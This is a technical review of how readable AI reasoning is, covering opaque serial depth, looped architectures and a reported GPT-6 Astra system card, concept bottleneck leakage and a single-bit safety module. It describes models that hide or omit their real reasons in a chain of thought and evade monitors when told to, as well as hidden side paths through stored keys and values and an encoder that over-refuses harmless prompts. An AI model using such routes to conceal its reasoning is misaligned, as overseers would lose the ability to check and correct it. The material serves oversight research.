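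Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but the same replacement worked on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a different layer. The team suggests that the plan may matter most at another layer or may span several tokens. The replacement changed only one position after one layer, so later tokens could still get the plan from other positions or from the keys and values of lower layers.

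## The written token as the bottleneck of decoder-only models

A language model depends on the text it writes, but not on the concept lists and explanations that other systems make from its activations. Most of today's large language models write a *chain of thought*, working through a problem in words before they answer, and every token they write becomes part of their input. Developers already monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Its value for monitoring depends partly on whether the model could have done the same reasoning without writing anything down.

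### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

While a decoder-only model computes a token, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier positions to later ones, but never down. What layer 60 computes at one position can reach layer 1 at the next only if the model turns it into a token, which the software then feeds back as input.

A Transformer can do a lot of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes a token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down some intermediate results, and a monitor can read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument for monitoring on this limit, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument precise.

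Suppose a 60-layer model has to carry out 200 instructions, each of which changes the result of the one before, and each instruction takes one layer. The model can carry out only 60 of them before it writes a token, so it has to write down at least three intermediate results. Padding the prompt with extra words wouldn't help, because it would only add positions that work in parallel, and any path through them would still pass through only 60 layers.

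The model might find a shortcut, though. It could merge instructions 1 and 2 into one while merging 3 and 4, and so on, then merge the results in the same way, finishing all 200 in eight rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that, with shortcuts of this general kind, a Transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can keep track of a changing state and work out whether two points in a network are connected. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a Transformer of fixed depth can do neither for inputs of every length. A modest increase in depth can therefore let a model solve much longer problems.

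Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes, a problem that most complexity theorists believe cannot be solved in a few parallel rounds.

Information from a decoder-only model's upper layers can return to its lower layers only through the written token, which is readable but carries only a few bits. The stored keys and values carry millions of bits from earlier positions, but only upward through the layers. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can therefore expect to see the intermediate results of a long calculation, but not everything the model noticed in the prompt.

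### Counting the steps between readable points

Layers are an awkward unit for this argument because it isn't clear what counts as one. An attention layer performs more sequential steps than a single matrix multiplication, and some designs add extra normalisation steps that rescale the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead use *circuit depth*, from complexity theory.

A circuit breaks a computation into simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. The depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without the size limit, every model would count as shallow, because a shallow but enormous circuit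 could store all the answers in a lookup table.

Someone then has to mark which points in the computation people can read. For each readable point u, let fᵘ be the function that computes it from the readable points before it. The *opaque serial depth* is

max over all readable points u of Depth(fᵘ)

In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the prompt and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is therefore the depth of the computation that produces a single token, usually the last, because it attends to the most text.

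The paper's worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A gate can add only two numbers, so adding four takes two rounds, and adding n takes log₂ n, rounded up.

First hidden layer: 1 (multiply) + 1 (ReLU) = 2

Second hidden layer: 1 (multiply) + 2 (add) + 1 (ReLU) = 4

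Output: 1 (multiply) + 2 (add) = 3

The total is 9. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest possible circuit for a large model, so the published figures are upper bounds, each from one particular circuit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds are:

| Model | Layers | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
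| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Each layer adds about 170 to 190 to the bound. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's bound, so the number of layers matters far more than the length. The bound is what the architecture allows, and a trained model may use much less.

### How depth grows in other designs

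The measure is most useful for comparing architectures that pass unreadable results forward in different ways. L is the number of layers, D the width of the vectors, T the number of tokens and C the number of reasoning steps. The last column counts only the main steps on the longest path, for 60 layers and 1,000 tokens or reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
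| Transformer | L (log T + log D) | 60 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1,060 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L C (log T + log D) | 60,000 |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next. An unreadable path can therefore run up through the layers and along the whole text, so L and T add. In *continuous latent reasoning*, the method used by Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each reasoning step then passes through all the layers again, so L and C multiply.

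The figure for latent reasoning assumes that nobody can read the vectors. If a method could reliably turn each one into words, the depth would fall to that of a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether this is possible, since some of the vectors may resemble ordinary tokens. They find no limit on depth for a model that keeps unreadable memories between conversations, because it could keep processing and storing the same item indefinitely.

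Text diffusion models, which write a whole passage at once and then revise it repeatedly, have low opaque serial depth if every draft counts as readable. But if one draft ends "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. Low opaque serial depth limits how much serial computation happens between readable points, while a chain of thought is useful partly because it also tends to explain the steps.

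### Whether mixture-of-experts models are shallower

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that computes depth bounds automatically, and applied it to one such model that used 11 billion parameters per token. The program computed a bound of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than ordinary ones.

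The mixture-of-experts model also has fewer layers than Gemma, 28 compared with 48. At Gemma's rate of about 235 per layer, 28 layers would come to roughly 6,570, so the number of layers explains about two thirds of the gap. The team also gave the mixture-of-experts model only 512 tokens of text, compared with Gemma's maximum of 128,000, but by the hand calculation, shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would lower its bound by only about 2%.

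Most of the rest may come from normalisation. Gemma 3 normalises its vectors before and after each half of a layer, and also normalises the queries and keys. In the hand calculation, these steps make up nearly half the depth of a typical layer in the 12B model. A standard Transformer layer normalises only twice, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their mixture-of-experts model as "vanilla".

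The comparison is therefore weak evidence about experts themselves. A simpler reason to expect some benefit is that experts run in parallel, so a designer can add parameters without adding steps and may then need fewer layers. Some researchers also propose monitoring which experts the router picks, but that is separate from counting steps.

### What counts as readable

These calculations depend on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people or other models can answer questions about the system's reasoning from what appears at a given point. The other is to check whether training mainly pushed the model to imitate human text or rewarded something else. They consider today's chains of thought readable by the second standard, but warn that much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks,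 could change this.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) wanted a standard that a developer could apply before training a model. They count a point as a readable bottleneck only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. The model's output must still consist only of tokens that got their meaning through this pretraining, and the model must not have been modified to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

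These conditions also rule out backpropagation through the tokens. Backpropagation trains a network by tracing errors backwards through it and adjusting the network to reduce them. If errors from the next step could be traced back through a token, training would turn the token into whatever worked best for that step, whether or not a person could understand it.

An interface can fail this standard even if it is narrow or uses plain English. In one proposed method, a model reasons in newly added tokens that have no meaning in any human language. Each token carries only a few bits, but a monitor can't tell what it stands for, so the depth accumulates over the whole chain. A system that passed its activations from step to step through natural language autoencoders would also fail, because training would have optimised the text to encode activations.

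Some methods feed the model a weighted mixture of several tokens at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count such mixtures as readable, since they are made of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues wouldn't, because pretraining didn't include mixtures and the mixtures have no clear equivalent in language.

Sheffield and colleagues' standard sounds stricter but is more lenient about ordinary training, because it still counts a chain of thought as readable after reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. They accept this so that the depth depends only on the design and training plan, and they recommend measuring actual monitorability as well.

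### The depth of a large model, with and without latent reasoning

Sheffield and colleagues also use different gates. Theirs can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can do the work of several in the earlier paper. For a standard Transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and S tokens of text, they estimate the depth as

L (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The logarithms come mostly from the long sums in matrix multiplications and attention. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives

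60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

If the same model took 1,000 latent steps before writing a token, its depth would be 1,000 × 5,160, or about 5.2 million. Doubling the length of its text would add only 60 to its depth.

The numbers in the two papers aren't comparable. For Gemma 3 1B at the same length, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 and Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490. The 5,160 above therefore doesn't mean that a 60-layer model is shallower than Gemma 3 4B. To avoid this confusion, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way.

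No open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000 by Sheffield and colleagues' measure. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so doubling depth takes about 16 times as many parameters. They expect depth to double every three to four years if training budgets keep rising at the recent rate. Even a small latent-reasoning model would far exceed that trend.

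A clear flaw of circuit depth is that it counts sequential steps regardless of how much work each one could do. The team found this problem in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of the model's 61 layers performs two normalisation procedures with a depth of 100 each, which adds 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 to the total. But each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so the model can't be doing any hidden planning there.

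The depth can also be lower than the software suggests. Mamba, a type of recurrent model, normally passes a hidden state from token to token. But its updates have a simple form that allows an equivalent calculation to do most of this in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a Transformer's.

### Encoder-decoders under the same measure

The same definitions give a result for encoder-decoders, which is a derivation from them and not a finding of either paper. The source text is readable and so is each output token, but the encoder output H is a list of vectors. The longest unreadable path therefore starts at the source, climbs through the whole encoder, crosses into the decoder's first layer and climbs through the whole decoder:

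depth = depth of encoder + depth of decoder

Splitting the 60-layer model above into 30 encoder layers and 30 decoder layers of the same width would increase its depth from 5,160 to about 6,660, because an ordinary decoder layer performs cross-attention as an extra step after self-attention. Of the 86 levels in each layer, about 50 belong to attention: 13 to compute the queries, keys and values, 7 to match them, 17 to average over the text and 13 to produce the output. A second attention step in each decoder layer therefore adds roughly 30 × 50 = 1,500 levels.

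T5Gemma 2 avoids most of this extra depth by merging the two kinds of attention. It still has two full stacks, each about the size of the Gemma 3 model it started from, so its opaque serial depth should be about twice that model's.

All information about the source has to cross the interface H, but H doesn't reduce the depth because it isn't readable. If the encoder instead produced an English summary and the decoder received nothing else, the depth would be that of the deeper half, about 4,080 in this example. An ordinary encoder-decoder fails the Redwood-style conditions of Sheffield and colleagues both because H isn't text and because training sends errors back through it.

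Letting the decoder write a chain of thought doesn't shorten the path, because every new token can draw on H again, and the encoder computed H without writing anything. The path doesn't get longer with each token either, since the decoder's output never returns to the encoder. Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models thus depend on the same bottleneck, the written token, but an encoder-decoder can do more computation before reaching it if each of its halves is as deep as the decoder-only model.

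### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with previous models. OpenAI had another model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced Astra's answer. At most lengths of reasoning, this monitor did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tended to write shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length.

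Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on competition mathematics with no chain of thought. It estimated that Astra could solve 30.9-minute problems half the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol could do the same for 3.6-minute problems. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

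Press reports suggested an architectural cause. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a new technique that improved Astra's performance but made it reveal less of its thinking. According to Fortune (2026), the technique is *recurrent depth*, in which the model runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Developers have good reason to want this, because the extra passes let a model compute for longer without using more memory or filling its context with text (*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, 2025).

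Raschka notes that repeating layers doesn't prevent a model from writing out its reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, as adding more layers would, so the model may need fewer written steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* similarly argues that a 32-layer model that runs twice per token is not inherently harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. The greater worry is that a company could train a model to use many passes, limit the number for now, and raise it later.

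OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the computation graph of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is far shallower than a model that takes a thousand latent steps. But Pachocki gave no absolute number, and GPT-4 isn't necessarily the right comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models, an increase that would take years at the usual pace.

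In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it is confident that architectural changes didn't cause the model's improved control over the content and style of its chain of thought. It doesn't rule out an architectural cause for the model's improvement in reasoning without text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported the claim more broadly, saying OpenAI was confident that architectural changes hadn't caused the drop in monitorability.

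By contrast, OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does better prediction of text in pretraining. The researchers treat such reasoning as an imperfect indicator of monitorability, and expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

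This makes it hard to say how much of Astra's change comes from depth. The length of the problems it solves without writing rose more than eightfold, while its depth probably rose no more than threefold. There's no reason to expect the two to rise in proportion, but a model that has learned to use each layer better could also do more in one pass, an improvement that opaque serial depth wouldn't measure.

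Outsiders can't calculate the depth of a model whose design is secret. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind Sheffield and colleagues' measure, therefore proposes that companies disclose the depth of their models, including internal prototypes with near-frontier abilities. It also wants companies to say whether their AI agents exchange or store information in unreadable form. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki himself co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which asked developers to report monitorability.

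### A side path through stored keys and values

Pachocki's assurance also depends on what "depth" includes. In a simple looped model, each pass reads the keys and values that the same pass stored for earlier tokens. Information still moves only upward, so running the whole model k times per token multiplies the depth by k, however long the answer is.

Some designs save memory by letting passes share storage. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but has room to store keys and values for only five. The sixth pass then overwrites what the first one stored, the seventh overwrites the second, and so on. The first pass on the next token reads what the sixth pass stored for the previous token, so late results reach an early stage without going through a written token.

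This path bypasses the bottleneck. Each new token allows about five more passes in sequence, so after 1,000 tokens the longest unreadable path could run through roughly 5,000 passes. The model would still have to write 1,000 tokens, but they could be filler while the important computation passed through the stored keys and values. Sheffield and colleagues agree that, in a looped model that shares storage across depths, depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

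OpenAI hasn't said how Astra stores its keys and values. Pachocki's statement rules out a side path of this kind only if he meant the longest unreadable path through an entire response, rather than the depth of computing one token. The objection doesn't apply to ordinary Transformers, where each layer reads only what the same layer stored. But for looped models, an auditor would need to know the storage scheme as well as the number of passes.

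### Necessary and honest chains of thought

Even a strict limit on depth shows only that a model has to write something down when a task is long enough. The text doesn't have to include the model's real reasons. For example, a model could choose which product to recommend in one forward pass, then write a detailed comparison that leads to it. The model might need to write the comparison to get the prices right, but still leave out why it chose the product.

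In one of OpenAI's tests with health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the change. A model can respond to such a change in very few steps, so the architecture doesn't force it to write about the change.

OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as using only lower-case letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In one case, Astra was asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. It only had to recall a name, so it didn't need to write out any reasoning.

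Harder tasks gave a different result. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A monitor that could see all of Astra's writing and actions detected the extra work every time. This supports the serial-reasoning argument, although the monitor was told to look for unrelated mathematics, and a monitor in real use may not be told what to look for. Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, but OpenAI has found no sign that it can hide reasoning it needs to write down.

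Sheffield and colleagues expect that many of the most dangerous things an AI system might do, such as planning to escape its developer's control, will require a lot of sequential reasoning. If so, a model would need a chain of thought in the cases that matter most. That seems plausible for elaborate plans, but it is less reassuring for a quick decision to do poor work, or for a model that can already solve mathematics problems that take a person half an hour in a single pass.

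Training can also make a necessary chain of thought less honest, even if developers reward or penalise only a model's final answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because the answer follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

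One check is to reword the chain of thought and see whether the model still gets the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this to test whether a model relies on a code hidden in its choice of words, since rewording should destroy the code. The check can't detect a false explanation in plain English, because rewording would preserve its meaning.

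## Layers, modules and interfaces designed to be read

People can read a chain of thought because language models learn from text that people wrote. A designer can also make an interface readable by deciding before training what each part should mean. Researchers have built such interfaces into image classifiers and language models, and car companies have built them into self-driving cars. In each case, how much the interface helps with oversight depends on what happens to information that doesn't fit the meanings the designer chose.

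### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design for classifiers. The first part of the model turns an image into scores for a list of named concepts, and the second part predicts the answer from those scores. If x is the image, g the first part and f the second, the model computes

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here the image affects the answer only through the list of concepts, so the interface is complete. The concept lists that Huang and colleagues attached to Llama described the model, but the model didn't depend on them.

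Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it identified 200 species of birds in photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts about features such as wing colour and beak shape. The training images need labels for all the concepts, but the finished model predicts the concepts itself.

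There are three ways to train the two parts. *Independent* training teaches g to predict the concepts and teaches f to predict the answer from the true concepts. *Sequential* training teaches g first and then teaches f to work from g's predictions. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

Here L_Y is the error in the answer, L_C is the error in the concepts, and a larger λ gives the concepts more weight. The results were:

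| Training | Arthritis grade, root mean square error | Bird species, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard model, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error on the birds. The bottleneck models' concept scores were also more accurate than those that linear probes recovered from the standard model. On the bird concepts, the error rates were about 3% for the bottleneck models and 9% for the probes. If an overseer already knows which concepts matter, training the model to produce them seems to work better than looking for them afterwards.

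The design also lets an expert correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and let the second part predict again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with radiologists' labels. Replacing two of the ten concepts lowered the error on arthritis grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting concepts also helped with the birds, though it took several groups of concepts to make a large difference. The simulation assumed that the experts never made mistakes.

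One model's predictions, however, got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its concept scores with the true concepts. They had trained this model jointly with a λ of only 0.01, so training put little weight on getting the concepts right. The second part of the model had apparently learned to use something in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

### How a labelled score can carry something else

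This problem is called *leakage*. Suppose a bird classifier gives "black wings" a score between 0 and 1, and that crows and blackbirds both have black wings. If the model learns to give crows 0.73 and blackbirds 0.81, a person will read both scores as "probably black", but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. A 16-bit score can easily hold this information, since identifying one of 200 species takes less than eight bits. If an expert then corrects 0.73 to 1, the correction erases the information about the species, and the model may name the wrong bird.

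*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage by giving the arthritis model only one concept at a time. A single concept doesn't determine the grade, so a model that used only that concept should do badly. Predicting from the concept's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts. Their single score must have contained a lot of information about the grade beyond the concept itself.

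Margeloiu and colleagues found that sequential training gave errors similar to those from the true concept, and they recommend independent training. But the sequential errors were lower for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the tenth, which suggests some leakage even when the first part is trained without the answers.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, confirmed this with a more extreme case. They trained a model to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both was always "no", so the concepts were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the two scores with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The scores reflect how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5, and a 9 probably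 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does.

One possible remedy is to add unlabelled scores to hold the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. A network given the true values of only two concepts had an AUROC of 87.5%. A jointly trained bottleneck model with labels for the same two concepts reached 99.9%, so its two scores must have contained information about the third. An added unlabelled score didn't reliably represent the third concept, and it sometimes contained information about the two labelled ones.

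Rounding every score to 0 or 1 greatly reduces the information the scores can carry, because it removes differences like the one between 0.73 and 0.81. But 112 yes-or-no concepts can still carry up to 112 bits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than the researchers expected.

A model can also predict a label correctly from features that have little to do with the label's name. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency methods to see which pixels affected the "wing pattern" concept, and the whole bird was highlighted. This may be because all birds of a species had the same concept labels in the training data, so a model that recognises the species from its head can predict the wing pattern without using the wing. The team also warns that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

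Leakage undermines the main reason for having the interface. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how a model's reasoning becomes more obscure to the people overseeing it as the model relies more on leaked information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists leakage as a weakness of models that use continuous scores and train both parts together.

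In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the scores with ordinary language. A multimodal language model writes a caption for each image, and a classifier receives only the caption. They call this design leakage-free by construction. It stops visual details from reaching the classifier in unlabelled numbers, and a person can read everything the classifier receives. But the classifier could still learn from incidental wording, if the captions for one species mentioned branches more often than those for another.

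### Concept layers in language models

No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to write, though ten concepts may be enough to grade a knee. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built concept layers for both text-classifying and text-generating models.

For classification, they asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each class and used a separate program to score how similar each concept was to each training text. They then corrected these scores by setting them to zero when ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a different class from the text's. This correction raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.12% to 98.06%, slightly above the 97.78% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

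The correction also puts the right answer into the concept labels. If "overpriced" is a concept for negative reviews, a favourable review that complains about the price gets a zero for it. The model learns a score that partly means "this review is negative". When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" concept, the model's prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 reviews. Another language model classified 2,162 of these reviews as complaining about prices. For the other 564, the score had affected the prediction without any clear complaint about prices, although that classifier may have missed some.

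For text generation, Sun and colleagues put an unlabelled layer beside the concept layer in Llama-3-8B, and both feed the layer that chooses the next token. The model could therefore rely on the unlabelled layer and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions uncertain.

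They tested the result by setting one concept to a high value and checking whether the model wrote about it. For news topics, it did so 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the adversarial training. For categories from an encyclopedia dataset, it did so 76% of the time, compared with 21%. The training gave the concept layer more influence over the text.

Despite these results, the unlabelled layer may still contain the information. As with amnesic probing, a linear classifier can fail to find something that a more powerful network could use. The training also targets only what is on the list, which for the news data was four topics. Anything else a monitor might need to detect, such as whether an article is misleading, can still pass through the unlabelled layer.

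The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled its training text automatically with more than 33,000 concepts. Steerling writes by filling in masked tokens, one block at a time. After its last layer has produced a vector h, a concept module splits the vector into three parts:

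h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the known concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its score. The second, û, is the same kind of sum over a much larger set of unknown concepts, which the model learned on its own and which have no names. The third is the remainder, ε = h − k̂ − û.

By this definition, the three parts always add up to h, so as long as the model keeps the remainder, its output layer receives the same vector it would have received without the split. The module is therefore more a breakdown of the vector than a bottleneck. The breakdown is informative because Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped the remainder during training and penalised overlap between the known and unknown parts.

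The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible token y splits exactly in the same way, where W_y is the layer's vector for that token:

ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

Madsen and colleagues summarise this with a measure called *concept contribution*. It adds the sizes of the first two terms and divides by the sizes of all three. Suppose the known concepts contribute 0.5 to a token's score, the unknown concepts 3.0 and the remainder 0.5. The concept contribution is

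(0.5 + 3.0)/(0.5 + 3.0 + 0.5) = 0.875

Steerling's average was 0.876, but in the example only an eighth of the score comes from concepts with names. An auditor therefore can't tell from the average how much of a prediction is readable. Concept contribution also rises as models get larger, but the unknown concepts could account for the rise, so the predictions of larger models may not be more readable.

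In a separate test of only the known concepts, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens that concept promotes most strongly. Steerling averaged 3.77, so the names are mostly reasonable but often imprecise. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that concepts can leak, such as a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's own concept scores with the labels during training, especially at the start.

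Interpretability doesn't seem to have reduced Steerling's performance much. The concept module takes up about 4% of its parameters, and its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That difference in compute makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts. Comparing smaller models trained with and without the module isolates its effect better, and from this comparison Madsen and colleagues conclude that the reduction in performance is small and doesn't grow with scale.

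The module comes after the last layer, so it shows a monitor what concepts make up the vector that selects the next tokens, but not the computation that produced that vector. If the model used 20 layers to compute how to mislead a user, the concepts might show only the topic of the misleading sentence. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

### One safety bit and the bits beside it

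In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) reduced the readable part to a single bit. They inserted a module halfway up Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. An encoder in the module reads the whole prompt and sets a safety bit to 1 if the model should help and to 0 if it should refuse. The module also has unlabelled bits for each token, and the upper layers receive both kinds of bit through cross-attention.

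The team first trained the encoder to separate 18,000 safe prompts from 18,000 unsafe ones. They then paired each of 9,000 ordinary instructions with a helpful answer when the bit was 1 and a refusal when it was 0. Because the instruction was the same in both cases, the upper layers could learn which response to give only from the bit.

They tested the model on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them:

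| Model | Harmless prompts answered, % | Harmful prompts refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| Safety bit forced to 1 | 95.2 | 39.0 |
| Safety bit forced to 0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Safety bit set by the encoder | 32.8 | 99.5 |

The bit works well as a switch. The encoder that sets it is much less reliable, and it caused refusals on two thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts, including "How can I kill a Python process?" These prompts are unusually difficult, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use.

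The average success rate over three sets of attacks fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. The abstract gives a range of 0–0.7%, but this is correct for only two of the sets. In the third, attacks that added a suffix to the prompt succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a version of Llama that the team simply fine-tuned on the helpful answers. The module also made the model less capable. Its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 36.1% to 24.0%, perhaps partly because the training data contained no mathematics.

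When the model generates text, the software picks the unlabelled bits at random before the first token, so they can't contain any information about the prompt. Feng and colleagues nonetheless describe these bits as carrying the meaning that the model needs to write its answer. In their test, changing the bits altered the wording of the answers. Ten random draws gave nine different answers to a request for health tips, but only one to "What is the capital of France?"

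So the question about France must reach the upper layers some other way. According to the published algorithm, the new module takes in the vectors from the lower layers as queries for cross-attention, alongside the bits. This is a side path around the safety bit, although Feng and colleagues don't describe it as one. The table supports this reading, because the model still refused 39% of the harmful prompts when the safety bit was forced to 1 and the other bits were random. It could do this only if information about the harm had reached the upper layers without passing through any of the bits.

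A 1 therefore shows a monitor that the encoder classified the prompt as safe, but not that the rest of the model detected nothing dangerous in it. The bit also stays the same for the whole answer, so it can't reflect anything harmful that develops while the model is writing.

The unlabelled bits would matter more if the encoder set them. With 16 unlabelled bits per token, a 100-token prompt would have 1,600 of them, about as many as it takes to store the text. These bits could hold a second safety judgement that conflicted with the labelled one. The training objective would limit this by pushing each bit towards a 50% chance of being 1, but a monitor couldn't rule out a second judgement by reading the safety bit.

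### Watching which modules a model uses

Instead of labelling numbers in a layer, a designer can assign different capabilities to different parts of the network and record which parts the model uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices already provide this record with almost no extra computation. These choices can be hard to interpret because experts in ordinary models often specialise in surface features of the text rather than in subjects or skills.

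Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, review several attempts to solve this. RouteScan uses the routing in existing mixture-of-experts models to audit their safety. Watts and Sokol cite it as evidence that routing choices can be informative even when nobody has decided what the experts should learn.

*Gradient routing* makes that decision during training. Normally, every training text adjusts all the parameters that helped to process it. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a mask m that depends on the text x:

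θ ← θ − η m(x) ∇L

Here θ is a parameter, η the step size and ∇L the gradient of the error. If the text x is about virology, m(x) can be 1 for the parameters of a virology module and 0 for the rest, so that only that module learns from the text.

SGTM (selective gradient masking) and GRAM use related methods on language models, mainly so that developers can remove a dangerous capability by deleting its module. According to Watts and Sokol, both have confined knowledge to modules, at least in small models, and SGTM lowered performance by roughly 6%.

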